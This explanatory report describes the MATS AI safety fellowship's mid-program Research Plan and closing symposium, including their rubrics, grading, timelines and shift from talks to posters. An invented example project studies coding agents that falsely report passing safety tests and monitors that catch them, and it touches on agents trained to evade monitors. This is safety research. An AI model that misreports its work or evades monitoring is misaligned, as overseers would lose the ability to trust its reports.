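# Research plans and symposium presentations in the MATS program

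## What MATS is and why it asks for a plan and a presentation

MATS is a research fellowship in AI alignment, security and governance. It pairs people who are new to AI safety with experienced researchers and supports them through ten to twelve weeks of full-time work on a project, mostly in Berkeley, California, and London. The name first stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars and later for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. MATS called its participants "scholars" in the early cohorts and now calls them "fellows", with no change in meaning.

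Besides the research itself, MATS has asked each scholar for two things it calls milestones. The Research Plan is a short document, due about halfway through the program, in which the scholar explains what danger the project addresses and what it should produce in the remaining weeks. The symposium presentation is a talk or a poster at the program's closing event.

The program has roughly doubled in size since the cohorts it has published the most detail about. In Summer 2023 it had 60 scholars and 15 mentors. MATS (2025) counted 98 scholars and 57 mentors in Summer 2025, and MATS planned for 120 scholars and 100 mentors in Summer 2026, its largest cohort up to then. Cohorts also run more often. The first autumn cohort ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December 2026, and MATS (2026) described it as part of a shift to three fellowships a year. The next cohort is scheduled to last twelve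 weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027 (MATS, 2026). According to MATS, scholars in that cohort get housing, food, travel, a stipend of $19,200 and a computing budget, and work in one of seven tracks that range from empirical research to biosecurity.

### Mentors, research managers and scholars

A mentor leads a stream, a set of projects under one research agenda, and has a large say in which applicants join it. Scholars can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and messages in between. Mentors differ widely in how much of the project they let scholars choose. Among the streams MATS lists for Autumn 2026, the Anthropic mentors pitch projects, let scholars try them for about a week, and match scholars to projects from the second week. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks set the direction themselves and leave the tactics to the scholar. One biosecurity mentor gives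 scholars wide latitude, as long as they and the mentor agree on the final choice. In Summer 2023, about a quarter of scholars reported total creative control, another quarter had an assigned project or picked one from a list, and the rest fell in between.

This affects what scholars have to do for the Research Plan. Those with an assigned project mostly have to work out why it is worth doing, while those free to choose their own still have to decide what the project is.

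Research managers are MATS staff who check in with scholars, usually every week, help with planning and obstacles, and report to mentors. The role dates from autumn 2023. Until then MATS had offered "Scholar Support", optional coaching sessions run by staff who did not normally meet the mentors. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) describes the trial that replaced it. A staff member held a compulsory weekly check-in with each scholar of one mentor, Ethan Perez, and asked about the project's progress, obstacles and computing needs, and any feedback for Perez. The answers went into a weekly report. Perez found that the notes gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins, and MATS made research management its main form of support from that winter on.

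The main argument for having research managers is that they save mentors time. In the winter survey, 95% of mentors said that time spent on one more scholar would have come out of their own projects. Research managers take over some of the goal-setting and troubleshooting. They also help scholars with the milestones, and that winter they ran a workshop and office hours on the Research Plan.

### Where the milestones fall

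The research phase lasts ten to twelve weeks. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, the summer 2024 phase ran from 17 June to 23 August. The plan was due on Friday 19 July, at the end of the fifth of ten weeks, and the symposium took place on the final day of the phase. An extension phase, in which some scholars continue their projects, began on 9 September.

In its 2026 pages, MATS keeps this order but presents it a little less strictly, saying that scholars "traditionally" submit a plan midway and present at the end. In January, MATS (2026) wrote that the first milestone had previously been a project proposal or a Research Plan, and that the second is a poster. The midpoint document and the closing event therefore look stable, though their exact form can change between cohorts.

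The extension has changed the most. It lasted about four months in 2023 and 2024 and now lasts six to twelve. MATS has recently accepted roughly 80% of the scholars who apply for it, and estimates that about 60% of all scholar time falls in the extension. The research phase therefore also serves as a trial for a longer stay, and the milestones are part of that trial.

### The reasons MATS gives

MATS gave three main reasons for requiring the plan in Summer 2023. It wanted to help scholars get better at goal-oriented research strategy, to have a basis for judging applications to the extension phase, and to make a later grant proposal easier to write.

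"Goal-oriented" has a fairly specific meaning here that depends on two terms. A threat model is an account of how AI could cause serious harm. A theory of change is the series of steps by which a project's results should reduce that risk. Suppose a scholar wants to build a test for hidden goals in language models. The threat model might be a system that behaves well under observation and pursues something else after release. The theory of change might be that the test detects such systems, developers run it before release, and they hold back any model that fails. Any of these steps can go wrong. The test may work only on small models, or developers may have no reason to use it. Writing the steps down at least lets the scholar see which one the project depends on.

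The grant proposal usually went to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaker to which many scholars applied for money to continue their work. According to MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the assignment sheet for that summer, MATS designed the plan to resemble its idea of an ideal LTFF application. This helped scholars at the time because outside funding was one factor in how MATS chose scholars for the extension. MATS now pays for the extension itself, so preparing scholars to write grant proposals probably matters less as a reason for the plan, though anyone who leaves to start an organisation will still need to persuade funders.

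The emphasis has varied between cohorts. For Winter 2023-24, Rocket and colleagues give strategy and grant writing as the reasons for requiring a plan. They say it was graded to give scholars feedback, to give MATS an internal measure of its own success, and "occasionally" to inform decisions about the extension. The 2024 sheet is more defensive, stating that the plan should not get in the way of research and should serve as a focus for critically evaluating the project and its significance. MATS estimated that the plan would take five to eight hours, in a program of about 400 hours.

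According to MATS's *Scholar Symposium Talk* (2023), the presentation is meant to develop scholars' ability to communicate their research and to give MATS, grantmakers and the wider field data on the projects. MATS also counted the talks and plans as an internal measure of the program's impact.

### The milestones as forcing functions

A forcing function is a requirement that makes someone do a useful task they might otherwise put off. The description fits both the plan and the presentation, but MATS did not use the phrase in the 2023 talk assignment or the 2024 plan assignment. The phrase appears in *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, an analysis of MATS cohort data whose title uses two abbreviations for the plan. The analyst concludes that the plan is "worth keeping as a fellow-side artifact and forcing function", regardless of how well its grades measure quality. The analysis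 is one of a set on MATS selection, dated 10 May 2026 and meant to inform the Autumn 2026 cohort. It is unsigned and is not on MATS's own website, so it is weak evidence of official policy, but it suggests that someone with access to the program's data saw the plan this way.

MATS mostly leaves readers to infer how these requirements help. Part of the explanation is surely that they make scholars scope their projects. A scholar can spend weeks reading, running small experiments and keeping several directions open, and this can look reasonable in any given week. Writing a plan with specific activities, outputs and dates makes the indecision hard to miss, because the scholar has to include one project and leave out others. The midpoint seems a sensible moment for this because some first results are in and there is still time to change course. MATS (2025) came close to stating this rationale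 when it told applicants that the plan would guide their work for the rest of the program. The 2024 sheet is less strict and allows experiments to deviate from the plan. Scoping will not help everyone equally. If the mentor assigned the project in week two, there may be little left to scope, and in an exploratory project, week five could be too soon to commit.

Communication is the reason best supported by MATS's own words. Improving it is a stated purpose of the talk, and MATS told scholars in its 2024 sheet that they need to know how to explain the importance of their work to funders and others in the field. MATS presents this mainly as a skill scholars take away from the program, but it could also improve the project. A scholar and a mentor who talk every week come to share vocabulary and assumptions that they stop noticing and that a reader from outside the stream does not share. If the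 scholar cannot explain to that reader why a result would reduce a risk, the writing may be unclear or the argument may be missing a step.

Plans and presentations can also create accountability by setting a deadline and providing an audience that will notice if the work isn't done. This is the most natural reading of "forcing function", but it isn't among the three reasons MATS gave for the plan. MATS describes accountability mostly as a job for staff. Scholar Support used to offer accountability reminders, and one scholar in the winter cohort credited a research manager with "encouraging me to do some things I was putting off" and following up afterwards. Another scholar in the winter survey said the program's overall structure helped with accountability and with sharpening the research, but didn't single out the milestones. Since research managers also remind scholars of milestone dates,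 it is hard to separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the weekly reminders.

The extension phase offers a rough comparison. MATS reports that it imposed little or no formal structure on this phase in spring 2024, and that conference deadlines, such as the 22 May deadline for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, tended to become the important milestones. Researchers seem to organise their work around dates even when the program does not set them. The symposium may add little pressure for scholars already aiming at a conference, but it may be the only fixed date for those who are not.

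### Helping scholars and judging them

MATS uses the same two assignments to help scholars and to evaluate them, and these aims conflict. To get help, scholars should write down what is going badly, such as a failed experiment or a doubt about whether the project matters, but wanting a place in the extension gives them a reason to leave those things out.

MATS observed in 2023 that scholars can be reluctant to reveal difficulties to mentors and others who evaluate them, so it kept Scholar Support separate from all evaluators. Research management partly ended that separation because it is meant to tell mentors how their scholars are doing, though MATS said it would share summaries of scholars' progress with their consent.

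The stakes of the milestones have also changed. In 2023 plan grades counted towards extension decisions, alongside mentors' endorsements and outside funding. The talk did not count, but MATS warned scholars that funders' staff might attend and that a presentation could help or hurt a funding application. In 2024 the mentor's assessment remained the primary criterion, and scholars were to assume that the mentor would take the plan into account. *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, a 2024 slide deck by MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd, listed the plan and the talk as "Evaluation milestones". By January 2026 the extension decision rested on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestones, in which reviewers and scholars do not know each other's identity. Blind review protects scholars from favouritism, but it does not make it safer to be candid about a plan's weaknesses, because reviewers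 can still mark the plan down for them.

Evaluation can give scholars a reason to work on the plan, though, which is an argument against dropping the evaluation and keeping only the help. Some scholars in Summer 2023 neglected the plan because they did not intend to apply for the extension, or already had funding and expected the plan to matter little. Grading can also reward candour to some extent, since the 2024 rubric covers whether a plan states its key uncertainties and likely failures.

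The timing of feedback is harder to defend. In 2024 MATS told scholars to expect comments on their plans by the end of the summer program, up to five weeks after submission. Comments that late can still improve a grant application or an extension project, but not the summer's experiments. Scholars who wanted feedback in time to change their experiments had to show a draft to peers, a mentor or a research manager before the deadline.

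## The Research Plan: what scholars write and how it is graded

The fullest public description of the plan is the Summer 2024 assignment sheet, in which MATS asked for about two to five pages on the project and the reasons for choosing it. MATS expected its own staff, and possibly an outside grant manager, to read the plan, so it recommended short, clear writing over exhaustive or technical detail. Scholars could use bullet points, raise unanswered questions, and submit one document for a whole team. MATS also recommended "reasoning transparency", a term from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for telling readers how confident you are in a claim and why.

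The plan opens with a project description of at most 120 characters and an abstract of at most 1,000. The scholar then presents a threat model. If the project doesn't address one specific route to disaster, the scholar can instead name a risk factor, which is a condition that makes disaster more likely, such as a race between AI developers. The next part covers the theory of change, the main ways the project could fail, and the reasons for choosing this project. The scholar then outlines the experiments and other activities planned for the program and what they should produce, such as a blog post or a symposium talk. The plan ends with a brief outline of what the scholar might do after MATS if the plan succeeds.

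MATS gave scholars a reading list on threat models and theories of change and four research plans from past cohorts, warning that its grading criteria had changed since scholars wrote those plans. Scholars in the previous cohort had more direct help. For that winter, Rocket and colleagues list a workshop on the plan itself and others on making research ideas concrete and building theories of change.

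### The 100-point rubric

Graders in 2024 marked each plan out of 100.

| Part | Points | What graders look for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model or risk factor | 20 | An explanation of how much the project could reduce the danger, how feasible that is, and how far others have neglected it |
| Theory of change | 40 | A reasonable mechanism leading from the research to lower risk; key assumptions; likely failures and possible misuse, with ways to mitigate them; logical, candid reasoning |
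| Planned activities and outputs | 40 | Specific work whose results would show whether the project succeeded; enough time and resources; a timeline, and how it would change if the work fails |

So 60 points go to why the project matters and 40 to whether the scholar can do it, though feasibility also comes up under the threat model. A scholar who plans a careful experiment but barely explains why anyone should run it could still lose more than half the marks.

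Graders score the threat model only on whether the plan *explains* the project's importance, feasibility and neglectedness, and they score the theory of change on whether the argument seems reasonable. A clear account of a doubtful danger could therefore earn most of the first 20 points.

The part on activities follows the SMART principles, a management checklist for goals that are specific, measurable, attainable, realistic and time-bounded. The hardest requirement in this part is probably that the planned work should yield enough information to evaluate the project's success. For example, "write a blog post" is specific and easy to check, but a scholar could write one about an inconclusive experiment.

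Graders give no separate marks for the work scholars propose to do after MATS or for results so far, although scholars have been working for a month by then. Graders also do not have to assess the technical method in detail.

No later assignment sheet or rubric appears to be public. MATS's March 2025 call for applications described the plan in the same terms, as a threat model or risk factor, a theory of change and a plan for the research. Scholars in the Winter 2026 cohort still wrote "Fellow Research Plans", and some based their symposium talks on them, according to MATS (2026), but the grading had changed by then. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, from the same unsigned set of analyses that called the plan a forcing function, gives average scores of 78.3 for Winter 2024-25, 79.8 for Summer 2025 and 2.8 for Winter 2026. The analyst attributes the drop to a different rubric.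 A companion analysis calls the new rubric the most ambitious in scope and suggests that it may measure something like "AI risk reduction" rather than how well a scholar does research. That would keep the emphasis on why a project matters, but the 60-40 split is safe to assume only for 2024.

### An invented example

Suppose a scholar arrives with the aim "study deception in language models". (The scholar, project and numbers are fictional, but the dates follow the Summer 2024 calendar.) This aim already fits within the description's 120-character limit, so the limit doesn't force the scholar to make it more specific.

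The threat model does more to define the project, because the scholar has to decide who would be deceiving whom and why that would be dangerous. Suppose the scholar chooses AI agents that write software. A company gives these agents more and more of its work, including safety testing, and relies on their own reports of what they did. If an agent reports that a safety test passed when it failed, the company may release a dangerous system. This choice excludes much other research on deception, such as work on models that flatter users or bluff in games. It also raises the question of whether a false report has to be a deliberate lie, which the scholar may not have considered. The difference hardly matters to the company, so the scholar drops the word "deception" and studies false reports of any kind. To show that others have neglected the problem, the scholar also has to find out who already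 works on it, and may discover that someone has already run the experiment.

For the theory of change, the scholar writes down a chain of claims:

1. Coding agents sometimes report success falsely.
2. A monitor, meaning another model that checks the agent's work, catches more false reports if it can read the log of the agent's actions as well as the report.
3. Developers will use such a monitor if it raises few false alarms.
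4. Staff will check the flagged work before anyone relies on it.

Here the scholar has to choose which claim to test, because five weeks isn't enough time to test them all. The claim about logs seems the easiest to test. The others go into the plan as assumptions, and the one about developers is probably the least certain. The scholar can't do much about that except measure false alarms as well as successes. The rubric also covers misuse. Publishing the false reports that the monitor missed could help someone train an agent to evade it, so the scholar decides to publish the detection rates but withhold those reports.

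Under activities, the scholar has to choose something to measure. The scholar gives an agent 500 programming tasks and rigs half of them so that the final test can't pass. Any report of a pass on a rigged task is therefore false. One monitor reads only the agent's report, and another reads the report and the log. The scholar adjusts each monitor so that it wrongly flags 5% of honest reports, then compares the share of false reports each one catches.

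The scholar also has to decide in advance what would count as success, say that the log raises the detection rate by at least 20 percentage points. This threshold determines how much data the project needs. With 100 false reports, the margin of error on each detection rate is about ten points at most, which is small enough to make out a difference of 20. The agent therefore has to report falsely on at least 100 of the 250 rigged tasks, and the scholar doesn't know whether it will.

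Because of this uncertainty, the scholar first runs a pilot on 50 rigged tasks, finishing by Friday 26 July, a week after submitting the plan. If the agent reports falsely on 20 or more, the main experiment goes ahead and ends by 9 August. The analysis takes another week, and the scholar spends the last week on a blog post and the symposium talk on 23 August.

If the pilot yields fewer than 20 false reports, the scholar falls back on instructing the agent to hide its failures. The scholar can still compare monitors, but only on agents told to lie. The results don't support the claim that agents report falsely of their own accord, so the scholar has to weaken the theory of change to match. Without a fallback, the scholar might discover the shortage of false reports in mid-August, too late to do anything about it.

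For work after MATS, the scholar proposes to test the monitor on agents trained to evade it. The description at the top is easiest to write last. This scholar's description is "Do action logs help a monitor catch coding agents that falsely report success?", which is 78 characters long.

### The link to grant applications

In 2024, the outline of later work would have been the starting point for an LTFF application. MATS explained that the plan mainly covers work during the program and the application mainly covers work afterwards, but that both require a threat model and a theory of change. The scholar in the example could reuse both parts and expand the paragraph on evasive agents into a full proposal.

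Rocket and colleagues report that many scholars in the winter cohort did reuse parts of their plans in this way, mostly to pay for the extension. Thomas Larsen, who made grants for the LTFF, held a workshop for them on how the fund made decisions and how much money it had. The midpoint deadline suited this purpose because, according to MATS's older *Frequently Asked Questions*, scholars who wanted the extension had to secure funding for housing, daily expenses and office space midway through the program.

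The plan is modelled on a grant application, which also helps to explain why the rubric gives so much weight to a project's importance. A mentor normally knows why a project in their own stream is worth doing, but a grantmaker has to compare it with projects from across the field and needs the scholar to explain why it matters.

According to MATS's current *Frequently asked questions*, scholars no longer need such grants for the extension because the program covers their stipend, housing and computing. Writing a plan in the old format is now mostly practice for later applications.

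### Graders and extension decisions

MATS has relied mainly on its alumni to grade the plans. Seven alumni and one staff member graded them in Summer 2023, and ten alumni did the following winter. In its retrospective on the spring 2024 extension, MATS also mentions "other contractors". The winter cohort had 63 scholars, so each grader would have read about six plans if every plan had a single reader.

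Alumni know the program and have a realistic idea of what a scholar can finish in five weeks, but they are less likely to know every subfield well. An alumnus who works on AI policy could tell that the plan for the monitoring project has a timeline and a fallback, but might not notice if 100 false reports were too few. The mentor is better able to catch that kind of mistake.

It is hard to tell how much the grade has counted in decisions about the extension. MATS has described it both as one of three criteria and as an occasional influence, which could both be true if the grade mattered mostly in borderline cases. MATS's older answers to applicants support this reading. MATS told them that its executive, and probably funders too, would ask for the mentor's endorsement and "usually defer to their judgment". MATS also accepted 36 of the 50 scholars from the Winter 2023-24 cohort who applied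 for the extension, so a low grade can't have excluded many people.

The plan could still affect the decision indirectly. Mentors were likely to read it, and scholars often used the same text in their grant applications, whose success also counted toward the decision. A muddled theory of change could therefore hurt a scholar's chances with the graders, the mentor and the LTFF.

MATS later seems to have given the plan more weight. In March 2025 it wrote that acceptance depended "largely" on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan. By January 2026 it had widened the review to both milestones. MATS is vaguer in its current answers to applicants, where it asks for a strong project and the mentor's endorsement and mentions "other supplementary information". Every version includes the mentor's endorsement, so a scholar deciding how to spend a week midway through the program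 would probably do better to impress the mentor with the research than to polish the plan for the reviewers.

### Whether the plan comes in time

The 2024 deadline left five weeks in the program, so a scholar who found a problem while writing the plan could still address it. Before submitting the plan, the scholar in the example works out how many false reports the experiment needs, and can run the pilot a week later.

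MATS promised the graders' comments only by the end of the program, so they could easily come too late. If a grader pointed out in the last week of July that the monitors might behave differently on rigged tasks than on ordinary ones, the scholar could easily fix the problem. After 9 August the main experiment would be over, and the scholar could only mention the problem as a limitation.

An earlier deadline would give scholars more time to act on comments but fewer results to plan with. Faster grading seems better. If each grader has about six short plans, a week should be enough, at least for brief comments on the most serious problem in each.

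MATS wrote in January 2026 that scholars usually scope their projects with their mentors in the early weeks, then keep revising a research plan while they check in with mentors and research managers. In a stream that works this way, the scholar has had several rounds of comments before submitting the plan for grading, and the plan mostly records decisions the scholar and mentor have already made.

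### When the mentor chooses the project

Scoping matters less for scholars who don't choose their own project. About a quarter of the Summer 2023 cohort were in this position.

The clearest current example is the Anthropic mentors' stream, which opens with a week of project pitches and trials. MATS says the Summer 2026 pitches came from dozens of researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations. The researcher who pitches a project normally becomes its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its key milestones. Scholars have their projects from the second week, so a plan due in week five comes about three weeks after the most important choice, which is the choice of project.

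Other streams narrow the choice in different ways. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, the mentors of a stream on scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue their own goals, set the general direction. Two biosecurity streams offer a short list of projects. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical research organisation, most scholars take on several projects during their stay, so a plan for a single project may not suit them.

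If a mentor had pitched the monitoring project, the scholar would have received the threat model and most of the experiment ready-made. The scholar might still have to choose the success threshold, the pilot date and the fallback, but in the rest of the plan they would be explaining the mentor's reasons for the project. This can still be useful, because a scholar who can't explain why the log matters may make bad decisions when the experiment goes wrong, and a mentor who reads the plan can correct the misunderstanding. But a scholar can also paraphrase the mentor's pitch without understanding it, and a grader would have trouble detecting that.

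MATS estimated that the plan would take five to eight hours but expected some people to spend significantly longer. It also cautioned that the plan should not get in the way of research. This applies especially to scholars with assigned projects, because they have fewer decisions to make. They could reasonably write two pages of bullet points, check them with their mentor and go back to their experiments.

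## The symposium: talks, posters and how they are judged

Scholars write the Research Plan before they have most of their results. At the symposium they present what they found, often to people who know little about the project. The most detailed public description of the presentation assignment comes from Summer 2023, when scholars were required by default to give a talk.

MATS gave each presentation ten minutes and suggested about five for the talk and five for questions. Scholars had to stop at ten minutes, even in the middle of an answer. The talks took place on Friday 1 September. Abstracts and slides were due at 6 pm on the Wednesday before, though scholars could update their slides after that. MATS estimated preparation at three to four hours, roughly half of what it later estimated for the research plan.

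Scholars had to describe a project, say what they had found and why it might matter, and explain how the work fitted into AI safety more broadly. They could present as a team, leave out their other projects, raise open questions and show incomplete results. Many probably needed to show incomplete results. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that the research phase ran for only eight weeks, from 10 July to 1 September, so scholars gave their talks on its final day. If MATS had insisted on finished results, scholars would have had a reason to pick easy projects.

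### The rubric

Audience members scored each talk out of 100. The rubric has three parts, each with five levels from "Poor" to "Amazing".

| Part | Points | Top level | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What? | 50 | Explains the project in detail; ties clear findings to its goals; outlines future research; shows mastery of the content | Leaves out the work or the findings, or badly misunderstands the content |
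| Why? | 30 | Connects the project to a plausible threat model; gives a full theory of change; deals with possible failures and hazards; is open about the reasoning | Gives no reason for the project, or one that makes no sense |
| Style | 20 | Useful visuals; confident delivery; compelling answers; time left for questions | No helpful visuals; incomprehensible or dull delivery; no response to questions; far too long or too short |

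The talk rubric gives 30 points to why the project matters, compared with 60 in the 2024 rubric for the plan, and half the marks to the work itself. This seems right for the end of a program, when scholars have something to report.

The rubric has no marks for how impressive a result is, so a scholar who finds that an idea doesn't work can score as well as one who finds that it does. It also has no separate marks for whether the experiment was sound. "Mastery of content" partly covers this, but few listeners could check an experiment in ten minutes, and a fluent speaker might still do well with a flawed experiment.

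The invented scholar who compares two monitors for coding agents might find that the monitor that reads only the agent's report catches 40% of false reports, while the one that also reads the log catches 68%. In a strong talk, the scholar opens with the example of a company that releases a dangerous system because an agent falsely reported that a safety test had passed. One chart shows the two detection rates. The scholar points out that the 28-point difference exceeds the 20-point threshold set in advance, admits that rigged tasks may not resemble ordinary ones, and proposes to test agents trained to evade the monitor. The talk takes five minutes and leaves time for questions.

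A weak talk on the same experiment may well contain more information than the strong one. The scholar starts with the history of research on deception, then lists the models and prompts, and doesn't show the chart until the ninth minute. The scholar never gets to the company or the safety test, and nobody has time to ask about false alarms.

### What to leave out of a five-minute talk

At about 150 words a minute, a five-minute talk is 750 words long. If the scholar divides them in proportion to the marks for "What?" and "Why?", about 470 words go to the project and its findings. The other 280 have to cover the threat model, the theory of change, possible failures and hazards. Nobody can be as thorough in that space as the top level of the rubric implies, and MATS told scholars to put clarity ahead of exhaustiveness. Graders must therefore be judging partly what the speaker chose to include.

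The scholar with the monitors can cut the pilot, the prompts and the fallback plan, but not the false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags every report would catch every false one, so the comparison between 40% and 68% means very little unless the audience knows that both monitors wrongly flag 5% of honest reports. To decide what to cut, the scholar has to work out which facts the conclusion depends on, which is also most of the work of writing an abstract.

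Cutting can also expose a claim that is too broad. "Logs help monitors catch lying agents" fits on a slide, but the scholar tested only one kind of agent on rigged programming tasks and never established that the agents were lying. A listener is likely to ask about this, and MATS advised scholars to prepare answers to probable questions. On the last day of the research phase, the scholar can't run another experiment but can still narrow the claim before publishing.

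### Audience and stakes

MATS told scholars to expect an audience of peers, staff, mentors and other people in AI safety, including some who might fund or hire them, and to dress accordingly. Everyone in the audience could see the rubric and score the talks. Scholars who presented in person had to watch and score at least two other talks. This was probably useful practice, since a missing theory of change is easier to notice in someone else's talk than in one's own. MATS promised scores and comments within a week, much sooner than it promised comments on the plan a year later.

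The scores didn't count towards the extension, but the audience could include staff from funders such as the LTFF and Open Philanthropy. MATS also warned that a talk might influence decisions about support after the extension. A scholar looking for a grant or a job therefore had more reason to care about impressing two or three people in the audience than about the average score.

Some research is risky to present to a mixed audience. AI safety researchers use the word "infohazard" for information that could cause harm if it spread, such as a reliable way to remove a model's safeguards. MATS asked scholars to tell Ryan Kidd as soon as possible if they or their mentor thought a talk would contain infohazards, and offered to discuss alternative arrangements, which it didn't specify. A scholar can often leave out the dangerous detail. For example, the scholar with the monitors would leave out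 the false reports that both monitors missed. If that detail is the main result, the scholar probably needs a smaller audience. The issue has become more pressing since 2023 because MATS now puts spotlight talks on YouTube and posters in an online gallery.

### Practice before the symposium

In Summer 2023 many scholars gave informal five-minute presentations at weekly "lightning talk" sessions. The symposium talk was also five minutes long, not counting questions. Rocket and colleagues also list a workshop that summer on the symposium talk, and office hours where scholars could work on their presentations with staff.

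MATS kept the lightning talks the following winter, describing them as a low-stakes way to develop presentation skills. Staff also helped scholars rehearse and answered questions about the assignment. Rocket and colleagues report that in the week of the symposium, MATS held a session of "PowerPoint Karaoke", in which scholars presented someone else's slides. This was presumably meant to be fun, and watching someone else struggle with a slide could also show a scholar that it needed work. One scholar said in the winter survey that a research manager had given feedback on presentations. Scholars who stayed on in London for the spring 2024 extension could keep practising at the lightning talks MATS organised on Tuesdays.

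The weekly sessions may help the research more than the symposium does. If a listener asks in week four why the monitor needs the log at all, the scholar can still change the experiment. By the symposium, the same question can only improve the write-up or the next project.

### From talks for everyone to posters

In Summer 2023, MATS fitted the symposium into one day by running talks in two rooms at once, for two hours before lunch and two hours after. That allowed 48 ten-minute slots for a cohort of 60 scholars, so some had to share a slot or not speak. Rocket and colleagues confirm that the talks didn't cover every scholar's work.

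The next symposium, in Winter 2023-24, took two days and had no parallel sessions. Rocket and colleagues explain that, with this change, attendees no longer had to choose between talks and the event was easier to run. Scholars still had ten minutes each, so the talks would have taken ten and a half hours even if all 63 scholars had spoken separately. Talks on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, filled the whole first day.

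By August 2025, MATS no longer had every scholar give a talk. At the symposium on 22 August, ten teams gave spotlight talks and all 98 scholars contributed to a poster session, according to MATS. At the symposium on 28 March 2026, all 87 scholars contributed to the posters, and MATS lists eight spotlight talks, one of which the speakers were unable to give. It isn't clear exactly when the format changed. MATS described the second milestone as a talk in 2024 and as a poster by January 2026.

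MATS doesn't seem to have explained the change, but the program's growth is a likely reason. Separate ten-minute talks for 98 scholars would take 16 hours and 20 minutes without breaks. The problem probably began earlier, since MATS had about 90 scholars in Summer 2024, whose talks would have taken about 15 hours.

Scale can't be the whole explanation, though, because many scholars work in teams and could share a talk. MATS lists about 70 posters from August 2025, and one talk for each would take under 12 hours. Talks for the 54 posters from March 2026 would take nine hours, which would fit into two days like those of Winter 2023-24. MATS may have wanted a one-day event, or doubted that anyone would listen carefully to 54 talks in a row.

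Smaller programs can give each speaker more time. PIBBSS, another research fellowship, spread its 2024 symposium over four days, with about four fellows speaking each day. Each fellow had 30 minutes, including questions, followed by a discussion room. Giving 98 scholars 30 minutes each would take 49 hours.

### How MATS chooses the spotlight talks

For August 2025, MATS wrote that it had invited ten teams to give talks "based on" the plans they had submitted midway through the program. This could mean that MATS used the plans to choose the teams, or that the talks were about the projects in the plans. The word "invited" makes the first reading more natural. The wording for March 2026 is more ambiguous, because MATS wrote only that several teams "gave" talks based on their plans.

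Neither post mentions who chose the teams or whether the plans' grades counted. MATS's page about the Summer 2025 cohort gives the number of talks but not how they were chosen. The ten talks in the 2025 program came from all six research tracks, with four from oversight and control, which also had the most posters. MATS could have arrived at that mix either by choosing the best plans or by aiming for a balanced program.

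If MATS selects speakers based on their plans, it chooses them weeks before the results are in. The teams get more time to prepare, and they keep the talk even if their result is negative. But a team whose best result comes in the last two weeks gets only a poster, while a team with a good plan may give a talk even though its experiment failed. Projects can also change after the plan is written. One of the 2025 spotlight teams, Simon Storf and Rich Barton-Cooper, built monitors to detect AI agents that covertly pursue their own goals. Their poster abstract describes a pivot from their original training setup to a monitor that is trained on synthetic data and reads only the agent's actions. A talk that stuck closely to an early plan could have left this out.

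Selection would also make the plan matter more, since a scholar who doesn't want to continue into the extension might still polish it in the hope of a speaking slot.

### Talks compared with posters

In a talk, the speaker decides what the audience hears and in what order, and has one chance to explain the project. The audience includes people who would never have sought the project out, so the same explanation has to work for a funder, a governance researcher and an interpretability specialist.

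At a poster session, visitors decide where to stop and what to ask. A scholar can spend two minutes telling a funder about the danger the project addresses and fifteen minutes discussing the experiment with a specialist. If one explanation fails, the scholar can try another on the next visitor. The poster also has to make sense when the scholar isn't there, especially in an online gallery. For the August 2025 symposium, MATS published an abstract of a few sentences for each project, along with a form for sending the scholars feedback.

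MATS also held two virtual poster sessions that summer for six remote scholars, with questions from research managers and peers. The published questions show how detailed these conversations can be. Someone asked Vishesh Saraswat, who worked on formal methods for checking programs, which step of the process had caused the most errors and how he had dealt with them. Jiachen Zhao had found a direction in a model's internal activity that lets the model ignore a step of its written reasoning, and someone asked him whether this direction stayed the same across models, tasks and layers. Scholars could use questions like these to plan their next experiment, but the five minutes after a talk rarely leave time for more than two or three.

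Posters therefore seem at least as good as talks for getting technical feedback. But most scholars no longer get to practice explaining a project to a whole room. About one scholar in seven spoke, with 15 of 98 on the 2025 spotlight list and 12 of 87 listed as giving talks in March 2026. A poster can also attract few visitors, especially if the topic is unfashionable or the scholar is shy. In 2023 scholars had to listen to and score at least two talks, but MATS hasn't described a similar rule for posters.

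MATS has also held evenings of research talks in London, where current and former scholars present their work and take questions. The program of a later evening includes "Unplanned Handover", the title of a project that had a poster but no spotlight talk in August 2025. Attendance is by approval, and each evening has room for only a few speakers.

### Poster grading and the 2026 cohorts

If the double-blind review still covers both milestones, as it did in January 2026, the poster now formally influences the extension decision, unlike the talk in 2023. But MATS does not mention poster scores in its accounts of the August 2025 and March 2026 symposia, and no poster rubric appears to be public.

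A double-blind review would also have to exclude the conversation at the poster, since a reviewer who talks to the scholar knows who the scholar is. Reviewers would have to judge an anonymous copy quickly, because the extension usually starts about two weeks after the main program. A scholar with a cluttered poster could therefore impress visitors with excellent answers and still do badly in the review.

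MATS doesn't appear to have published an account of its two most recent symposia, for the Summer 2026 cohort and the autumn one. For both cohorts, it mentions only the customary closing symposium. Separate ten-minute talks for the 120 scholars on MATS's *Summer 2026* page would have taken 20 hours, so both events may well have combined spotlight talks with posters for everyone, but this is a guess based on the two previous symposia.

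## Evidence on whether the two assignments help

The evidence on whether the plan and the presentation help consists of grades, survey answers and comments from participants, mostly in Summer 2023 and Winter 2023-24. MATS doesn't appear to have run the cleanest test, which would be to require the assignments of only half a cohort and compare the two halves' results.

### What the grades can and can't show

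The average research plan scored 74 out of 100 in Summer 2023. Rocket and colleagues report a median of 76 for the following winter, with medians of 15 out of 20 for the threat model and 32 out of 40 for both the theory of change and planned activities. Talks scored 86 in both cohorts, though Rocket and colleagues call the winter figure a median in their summary and an average later.

They conclude that most scholars can effectively formulate and present a research plan. That may well be true, but scholars may have been able to do this before they arrived. Each scholar wrote one plan and gave one talk, and nobody knows what scholars would have scored on the first day. The rise from 74 to 76 isn't evidence of improvement, because one figure is an average and the other is a median, and they cover different scholars with largely different graders.

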